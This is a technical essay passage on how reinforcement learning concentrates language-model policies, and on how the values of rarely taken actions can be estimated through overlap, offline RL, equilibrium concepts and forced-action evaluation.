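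GRPO normally stops reinforcing a token once its probability has risen by 20% since the answers were sampled. A token with probability 0.5 can therefore rise to 0.6, but one with probability 0.0001 can rise only to 0.00012. When Jin and colleagues raised the limit to 28%, the model gained some variety instead of losing it.

None of this makes a probability exactly zero. As Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, point out, a softmax leaves every finite output that the rules allow with some positive probability. Exact zeros usually come from how a system selects tokens afterwards, either by always taking the top-scoring one or by truncated sampling. Truncated sampling keeps a set of probable tokens, gives the rest zero, and rescales the kept ones so that they add up to 1. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, write it as

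P′(y) = P(y) / Σ P(kept tokens) if y is kept, and 0 otherwise.

A common version keeps the most probable tokens until their total reaches 0.9. If three tokens have probabilities 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, it keeps the first two, and the second gets a sampling probability of 0.10 / 0.95, or about 10.5%. If training then changes the probabilities to 0.92, 0.05 and 0.03, this version keeps only the first. The second token's sampling probability drops to zero, although the model's probability for it has only halved.

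### How concentrated trained language models become

Researchers usually measure variety by entropy, −Σ p × ln(p), which is zero when one option is certain and highest when all options are equally likely. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of options. Yang and colleagues average the entropy over the tokens of an output and call the resulting number the branching factor. In the Llama-2 and Llama-3 families, they found that models trained to follow instructions had branching factors two to five times lower than those of the base models they came from. The difference was greatest in the first few tokens.

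Average entropy can be low even when a model is uncertain about some tokens. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) reports that language models generate most reasoning tokens with low entropy and a small share with high entropy. Reinforcement learning mainly alters the high-entropy tokens, which often determine the direction of the reasoning.

Zhou and Li measured this kind of decision directly. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target, such as 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9. A program can list every valid solution, so the researchers knew which ones a model had stopped producing. They grouped solutions by their opening, meaning the first number and the first operation. For example, the opening "4 ×" can continue as 4 × 7 − 9 + 5 or as 4 × 9 − 7 − 5. They trained one three-billion-parameter Qwen model with PPO, an older algorithm related to GRPO, and examined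 public checkpoints of a similar model trained with GRPO.

Wu and colleagues compared models before and after training on tasks with automatically checkable answers. One of their main examples was ProRL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that its developers had trained for a long time with measures to keep it exploring. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes training a search agent over 250 steps.

| Model | Measure | Before or early | After or late | Source |
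|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search agent | Entropy per token | 0.188 | 0.070 | *What Broke & Why* |
| Llama, largest reductions | Branching factor at the start of an output | 12 | 1.2 | Yang and colleagues |
| Qwen, GRPO | Entropy of the opening | 1.585 | 0.760 | Zhou and Li |
| Qwen, PPO | Share of valid solutions found in 320 attempts | 0.337 | 0.111 | Zhou and Li |
| ProRL | Entropy per token | 0.44 | 0.52 | Wu and colleagues |
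| ProRL | Entropy of the final answer | 1.30 | 0.66 | Wu and colleagues |

By these figures, the policies became strongly concentrated, but the probability left for other actions was, on average, still far from zero. Over the GRPO run, the effective number of openings fell from about 4.9 to 2.1. If the search agent chose between only two tokens at each step, and its entropy was in natural-log units, the rarer token's probability would have fallen from about 4.6% to 1.3%.

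The ProRL rows also show that the result depends on what one counts as an action. ProRL became less certain of its next token but more certain of its final answer. If we count each complete text as a separate action, even typical outputs become very improbable. Yang and colleagues explain that for long outputs, the average negative log-probability per token is close to the average entropy. A typical 200-token output from a model with an entropy of 0.070 per token therefore has a probability of about e^(−14), or one in 1.2 million. It makes more sense to ask about a class of outputs, such as all solutions that begin with "4 ×".

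The Qwen model trained with PPO became more accurate while losing solutions. Its chance of solving a puzzle in one attempt rose from 5.1% at step 50 to 28.5% at step 275. Wu and colleagues found a similar tradeoff in a leg-counting task. In one attempt per question, the trained model answered 28% correctly and the base model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts per question, the trained model solved 30% and the base model 40%. In 14 of 15 comparisons in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026), another three-billion-parameter Qwen model found fewer kinds of solution after training. It could solve 73 of 128 Python problems in more than one way before training, but only 22 after training with one of the algorithms.

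Concentration isn't inevitable, though. Jin and colleagues rewarded entropy whenever it fell below a threshold, which kept it near its original level, and their model became more accurate than one trained without this reward. Zhou and Li examined a seven-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model that went through two other kinds of training before reinforcement learning. Its accuracy rose at each stage, and the entropy of its first calculation hardly changed.

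### Overlap and Jeffrey's restriction

Suppose we want to estimate an action's value from a log of past decisions. Causal inference, the field that studies how to estimate effects from data, has a condition for this called overlap, or positivity. Let b(a given x) be the probability that the policy that produced the log takes action a in situation x. Overlap requires

b(a given x) > 0

in every situation x for which we want the value of a. Statisticians often require b to stay above some fixed level, such as 0.01, because very small probabilities cause trouble even when they are positive.

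Jeffrey's restriction concerns whether an action's value is defined given the agent's beliefs, while overlap concerns whether that value can be estimated from data, given how the data arose. Either can hold without the other. A routing program may assign zero probability to taking the back road this morning, which leaves Jeffrey's ratio undefined, even though last year's program took that road half the time and left plenty of data. Another program may give the back road a one-in-a-million chance, which is enough to define the ratio, but have a log in which no van ever took it.

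Overlap can also fail even when an action is fairly common. The current routing program takes the back road on 20% of trips, but only when the motorway is jammed, so its log has no back-road trips from mornings when the motorway was clear. Someone who checked only the overall rate would miss this.

Even with overlap, the log must record everything that affected both the choice and the outcome. If a driver sometimes overrode the program after seeing ice on the back road, and nobody recorded the ice, the remaining trips on that road would make it look safer than it is.

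### Estimating the value of a rare action

The standard estimator gives more weight to actions that the policy seldom takes. Suppose a log has n decisions, all made in the same kind of situation, and the policy took action a with probability p each time. Let Y be the utility that followed each decision. The inverse-probability estimate is

V̂(a) = (1/n) × Σ Y / p,

where the sum covers only the decisions on which the policy took a. The policy takes a with probability p, and we then divide the utility by p, so these two factors cancel on average. The estimate is therefore correct on average for any positive p. Its variance is

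(E(Y² given a) / p − V(a)²) / n,

which is roughly E(Y² given a) / (n × p) when p is small. The variance depends on the number of times we can expect to see the action, n × p, and a large log doesn't help if almost all of it concerns something else.

The back road with the level crossing is worth 10 on three mornings in four and −2 on the fourth, or 7 on average. If the program takes this road at random with probability one in a million, and the log has a million decisions, we should expect one observation. There is a 37% chance of none, a 37% chance of exactly one and a 26% chance of more. With no observations, the estimate is 0. With one, it is either 10 or −2, so it can't be close to 7. The standard deviation of the estimate is √76, or about 8.7.

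To reduce that to 0.5, we would need about 304 observations, which means a log of 304 million decisions. Averaging the utilities that followed the action works better here and needs about 108 observations. But that average is the total of those utilities divided by the number of times the policy took the action, so with no observations it is 0/0. It is then undefined, as Jeffrey's formula is for an action with probability zero, even though this action's true probability is positive.

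The problem is worse for sequences of decisions, because the weights multiply. A plan of five actions, each with a logged probability of 0.1, appears about once in 100,000 attempts, so each appearance has a weight of 100,000 when we evaluate the plan.

Wu and colleagues describe the same limit for a model's rare successes. If the chance of success is s, then n independent attempts include at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ, so successes with a chance far below 1/n are usually missed. If an action doesn't occur in 320 independent samples, we can be 95% confident that its probability is below about 0.93%, but we can't tell from the samples whether it is one in a thousand, one in a billion or zero.

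### When the data contain no examples

If the policy never takes an action in some situations, more data won't correct the estimate. Suppose we want to know how often the van would be on time if it always took the back road. With the same chances as before, 0.9 on the 80% of mornings that are clear and 0.5 on the rest, the answer is

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82.

The log contains only the second part. The inverse-probability estimate converges to 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, because clear mornings add nothing to the sum. Averaging over the trips in the log gives 0.5. Both estimates become more precise as the log grows, but neither approaches 0.82.

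One remedy is to fit a model and let it fill the gap. Suppose the van is on time with probability 0.95 when it takes the motorway on a clear morning. We could fit

estimate = w₀ + w₁ × jam + w₂ × back road,

where "jam" is 1 on jammed mornings and "back road" is 1 for the back road. The log has only two kinds of trip, so it requires w₀ = 0.95 and w₀ + w₁ + w₂ = 0.5. Any w₁ and w₂ that add up to −0.45 fit perfectly. The estimate for the back road on a clear morning is 0.95 + w₂, which the log leaves open.

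A training algorithm still produces an estimate for the back road on a clear morning. If gradient descent starts with all three weights at zero, it finds the smallest weights that fit the data, and the estimate is 0.725. If we instead code the road as 1 for the motorway and 0 for the back road, the same procedure gives 0.483. Both versions fit every trip in the log, and the difference comes entirely from how we coded the roads.

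A neural network that estimates values has the same problem, with many more weights. It computes an output for any action we give it, whether or not its training data constrain that output. Sometimes the extrapolation is good, since a network trained on many similar roads in clear weather may have learned something that applies to this one. But we can't tell from the output alone whether it rests on relevant data or on an accident of training.

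This is a central problem for offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy from a fixed log without letting it try anything new. Overestimates of untried actions do the most damage, because the learner favors the actions with the highest estimated value. Suppose ten untried actions are all worth 0, and a value model estimates each with an independent, normally distributed error of standard deviation 1. There is an 82% chance that at least one of them looks better than a familiar action correctly valued at 1. An offline learner can't discover the error by trying the action, and it may also use the inflated value to estimate the value of earlier actions. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2019) calls this extrapolation error and proposes limiting the learner to actions like those in its data.

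With that limit, we answer a narrower question. For the van, we can estimate how well the back road does on jammed mornings, but we do not try to estimate it on clear ones. This is sensible if we want to improve a policy safely, but we still have no value for the action the policy does not take.

A third remedy is to report a range. The chance of being on time on a clear morning must be between 0 and 1, so if the van always took the back road, it would be on time between

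0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.10 and 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.90

of the time. A pessimistic learner uses the lower end. The present program is on time 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.86 of the time, so the pessimist keeps it. Here that is the right decision, because always taking the back road would give 0.82. But if the back road were on time 99% of the time on clear mornings, always taking it would give 0.89, and the pessimist would still reject it, because the log and the lower bound would be the same. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) built a less extreme form of pessimism into *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, which pushes down the estimated values of actions that the data don't contain.

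Better value estimates don't solve every problem. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, found that offline policies often failed because, once deployed, they reached situations outside their data. Taking an action the policy normally avoids can cause the same problem, since it may lead to situations the data don't cover.

Older versions of a policy can sometimes supply the missing data. Zhou and Li drew half of a fixed number of samples from the step-50 version of their PPO model and half from the step-275 version. This recovered 21.1% of the valid solutions, compared with 11.1% when all the samples came from the later version. The early version still used openings that the later one had dropped, but it was worse at completing solutions, so its results understate how well those openings would work for the later model.

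### Shifting the probabilities slightly

The statistician Edward Kennedy proposed a way to avoid the overlap condition in *Nonparametric Causal Effects Based on Incremental Propensity Score Interventions* (2019). Instead of asking what would happen if everyone took an action, we ask what would happen if its odds were somewhat higher. If the action has probability p and we multiply its odds by δ, the new probability is

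q = δ × p / (δ × p + 1 − p).

With δ = 2, a probability of 0.2 becomes 1/3, and one in a million becomes about two in a million. A probability of zero stays at zero and a probability of one stays at one, so the shifted policy never does anything that the original policy doesn't. Overlap therefore holds automatically. When δ is 2, each decision in the log gets between half and twice its normal weight, however small p is.

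In a softmax policy with two actions, the odds of one action over the other are e raised to the difference between their scores, so doubling the odds adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to the difference. Kennedy is then asking what would happen if training raised the action's score a little.

Knowing how expected utility changes when a policy shifts slightly toward an action helps someone decide how to adjust the policy, but it gives little information about the action itself. Suppose the usual action has utility 5, and the alternative has utility 10 and probability one in a million. Doubling the alternative's odds raises the policy's expected utility by about five millionths. Recovering the difference of 5 between the two actions means dividing that gain by one millionth, which magnifies any error in it a million times. If the alternative has probability zero, doubling its odds has no effect, so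 we learn nothing about its utility.

### Why experience may never correct a wrong value

A learner that is still acting has an advantage over a fixed log, since it could try the action and see. But it may have no reason to. Suppose a learner chooses between two options, one worth 5 and the other worth 10. It keeps an estimate Q for each, takes the option with the higher estimate, and then updates only that one:

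new Q = old Q + 0.1 × (reward − old Q).

Suppose a learner always takes the option with the higher estimated value. It correctly estimates the first option at 5 but estimates the second at 4, when the second is actually worth 10. It takes the first option, receives 5 and leaves both estimates unchanged, so it makes the same choice every time. Each choice yields 5 less than the second option would have, but the learner's records contain no evidence of a mistake because it never tries the second option.

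If the second option were worth 3 and the learner's estimate were 12, it would take that option and lower the estimate after each try. By the fifteenth try, the estimate would be below 5 and the learner would switch. As in the five-and-ten problem, acting corrects estimates that are too high but not those that are too low, though here a poor first guess is enough for the learner to get stuck.

Trying every option once doesn't always help. Suppose the second option gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, for an average of 6. A learner that tries each option once and then always picks the one with the highest average reward so far has a 40% chance of getting 0 from the second option, in which case it takes the first option forever.

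Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, found this kind of behaviour in Google's Gemma 2 language models. The models played a game with 10 or 20 buttons, each with its own average payoff, and had 50 turns to earn as much as they could. With 10 buttons, the smallest model tried 40% of them on average and the larger ones 65%. With 20, even the largest models tried only 45%. Within about ten turns, they usually settled on the best button they had found. The models' written reasoning was correct 87% of the time, but when it was correct, they still made the greedy choice in 64% of their actions, so ignorance of the right method doesn't fully explain the behaviour.

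Reinforcement learning made the models in these experiments explore more, though still less than they should have. Schmied and colleagues credited each choice with the rewards that came after it, so a model could earn credit for pressing a new button if it later used what it learned to get rewards. Training on one-off puzzles gives no such credit for trying an unfamiliar method. This suggests that other models lose variety partly because of what their training rewards.

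### Self-confirming and subjective equilibrium

Economists call the corresponding situation in games a self-confirming equilibrium. In Drew Fudenberg and David Levine's 1993 paper of that title, each player's strategy must be best given her beliefs about how the others play. Her beliefs must be right about everything she observes, but they can be wrong about what would happen after moves that nobody makes.

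In Ann and Bob's game, Ann can stop and take 2, or play Left, which pays her 3 only if Bob guesses Left. Suppose she is sure that Bob would guess Right, but he would actually guess Left. She stops, which is best given her belief, and Bob never gets to guess. Nothing she sees contradicts her belief, so this is a self-confirming equilibrium. It isn't a Nash equilibrium, the usual standard in game theory, because Bob would guess Left and Ann would therefore gain by playing Left. Trembling-hand perfection and sequential equilibrium also exclude it, because both require Ann to be right about Bob's strategy, including the part he never uses.

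In *Unintended Consequences*, Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026) study the same trap for an agent acting alone. The agent is unsure which causal model of the world is true. It picks the action with the highest expected value, counting both the immediate utility and what it expects to learn. An action and a set of beliefs form a steady state when the action is best given the beliefs and its results never change them.

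Halpern and colleagues describe an imaginary tribe that performs a ritual before every sunrise, believing that the sun wouldn't rise without it. The tribe values performing the ritual at 9 and skipping it at 0. The sun rises each day, as both the true model and the tribe's model predict. A single morning without the ritual would expose the error. The tribe has a conditional probability system, so it already has beliefs for the case where the sun rises without the ritual, and it would switch to the true model at once. But it sees no benefit in the test because it is certain that the sun wouldn't rise.

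So an agent can have the true model available and never use it. Halpern and colleagues show that, in a world without chance, an agent that can represent the true model always reaches a steady state, but its beliefs there may be false. They also describe an agent that allows for surprises it can't describe and assigns a value to being surprised. Such an agent may test an unfamiliar action, though mainly when the familiar ones yield little.

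When payoffs are random, an agent may never settle on one action. In another of their examples, two options each pay off half the time, but the agent considers only two models, both false. One predicts that the first option pays off 75% of the time and the second 50%, and the other predicts the reverse. Whichever option the agent takes, it sees a payoff rate of 50%. This is evidence for the model that predicts 75% for the other option, so the agent eventually switches. It keeps switching forever, always overestimating the option it isn't taking.

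Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer's *Subjective Equilibrium in Repeated Games* (1993) develops a related idea for players who meet repeatedly. Each player has a theory of how the others will respond to her, and acts as well as she can according to that theory. In a subjective equilibrium, the theories correctly predict what the players will see, but can be wrong about responses to moves the players never make.

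Meulemans and colleagues extend this to agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is the best one given its beliefs about the world, including its beliefs about itself and how similar other agents are to it. They prove that their agents approach such an equilibrium if the agents give enough weight to the true hypothesis. They contrast this with an embedded equilibrium, in which agents respond to their actual similarities.

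The gap between the two matters for an agent that faces its twin. Suppose two identical programs always act nasty, and each gets 1. Each correctly believes that if it acts nasty, the other certainly will too. Each also believes that if it acted nice, the other would do so with probability only 0.1. Acting nice then seems to be worth 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, which is less than 1, so both go on acting nasty. But because the programs are identical, if one chose to act nice, the other would too, and each would get 5. The grain of uncertainty that Meulemans and colleagues require ensures that acting nice has a defined value, but nothing in these programs' shared history would lead them to revise the 0.1.

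### Forcing an action

An evaluator can break this pattern by making the policy take the action. With a routing program, she can override its choice in a simulator and watch what happens to the van. With a language model, she can write the first few words of its answer and let it continue.

Zhou and Li did this with Countdown. They split the chance of solving a puzzle by a given opening into two factors:

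P(solve by the opening) = P(choose the opening) × P(finish, given that the model chose it).

To test the second factor on openings the model seldom chose, they wrote an opening for it, such as "Let me try: 4 *", and had the model complete the solution. At step 275 of the PPO run, the model produced a valid solution with a given opening 21.2% of the time when they supplied the opening and 1.8% of the time when they didn't. At step 50, the rate with supplied openings had been only 11.3%. So the model had become better at completing solutions from these openings, even though it had almost stopped choosing them.

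The clearest cases were 28 openings that the model had used at step 50 but didn't use once in 320 samples at step 275. When forced to start with these openings, the later model finished 52.9% of the solutions. Judged only by its free samples, it would have seemed to have lost the ability. Those samples were drawn using truncated sampling with a cutoff of 0.9, so some of these openings may have had exactly zero probability of being sampled.

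Zhou and Li mark the forced success rate with the word "do", Pearl's notation for an intervention, because it can differ from the success rate when the model chooses the opening itself. Suppose a model writes a helpful observation in 10% of its attempts. After the observation, it chooses "4 ×" half the time and succeeds with 90% of those attempts. Without the observation, it chooses "4 ×" only 1% of the time and succeeds with 20%. The overall success rate when it chooses "4 ×" is

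(0.1 × 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 0.79.

If an evaluator inserts "4 ×" at the same point in every attempt, the rate is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27. The first figure is higher because the model tends to choose this opening when it has already found a way to use it. The difference can also be reversed. For example, an agent might turn right only because a cosmic ray has damaged it, while forcing an undamaged agent to turn right gives a better result.

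An ordinary language model's next-token probabilities depend on the preceding text, regardless of whether the model or an evaluator wrote it. If an evaluator reproduces everything the model would have written before and during an action, the continuation has the same probabilities as if the model had chosen the action itself. Differences between forced and chosen actions therefore come from differences in the surrounding text, or from information the model's choice carries about something outside the text, such as a fault in a tool it is using.

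A model may also abandon a forced action. In Zhou and Li's main test, the model found a valid solution after a forced opening 26.1% of the time, but about 5 of those percentage points came from solving the puzzle by a different route. When they inserted an opening that couldn't lead to a solution into the model's failed attempts, the model still solved 6.9% of the puzzles by starting again. An evaluator who counted only final successes would therefore credit the forced opening with solutions the model found by abandoning it.

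The result also depends on what happens after the forced action. In Countdown, the model has only six to ten tokens left after the opening. On longer mathematics problems, Zhou and Li forced first calculations that the base model had used but the trained model had not, and the trained model succeeded 85.0% of the time on one set of problems and 71.3% on another. In a long task, a forced action may put the policy in situations that never came up in training. Suppose the back road leads to a junction that is new to the routing program, which takes a wrong turn there and arrives late. The test correctly shows that forcing the back road gives a bad result with this program. But if developers retrained the program to use the back road regularly, it would learn the junction, and the road might be the better choice.

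Another weakness of a simulator is that its designers have to specify what the untaken action leads to. If they built it from the program's own log, it contains no evidence about the back road on clear mornings, and forcing the program to take that road in the simulator only reproduces the designers' assumption about the result. Actually driving the back road on a clear morning would provide new evidence.

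An evaluator could instead ask a language model what it expects an untaken action to lead to. Yamin and colleagues developed two tests of whether a model's stated probabilities match its decisions, and applied them to medical diagnosis. In the first, the model's decision shouldn't help us predict whether a patient has a disease once we know the probability the model stated. If it does, the decision reflects information that the stated probability left out. In the second, the model's decisions should shift in a consistent direction as its stated probability rises. They found that stated probabilities left out some of what the decisions revealed, though not much in the strongest models. But a model that always made the same decision would pass both tests whatever probabilities it stated, so the tests can't confirm the stated beliefs of a policy that never takes the alternative.
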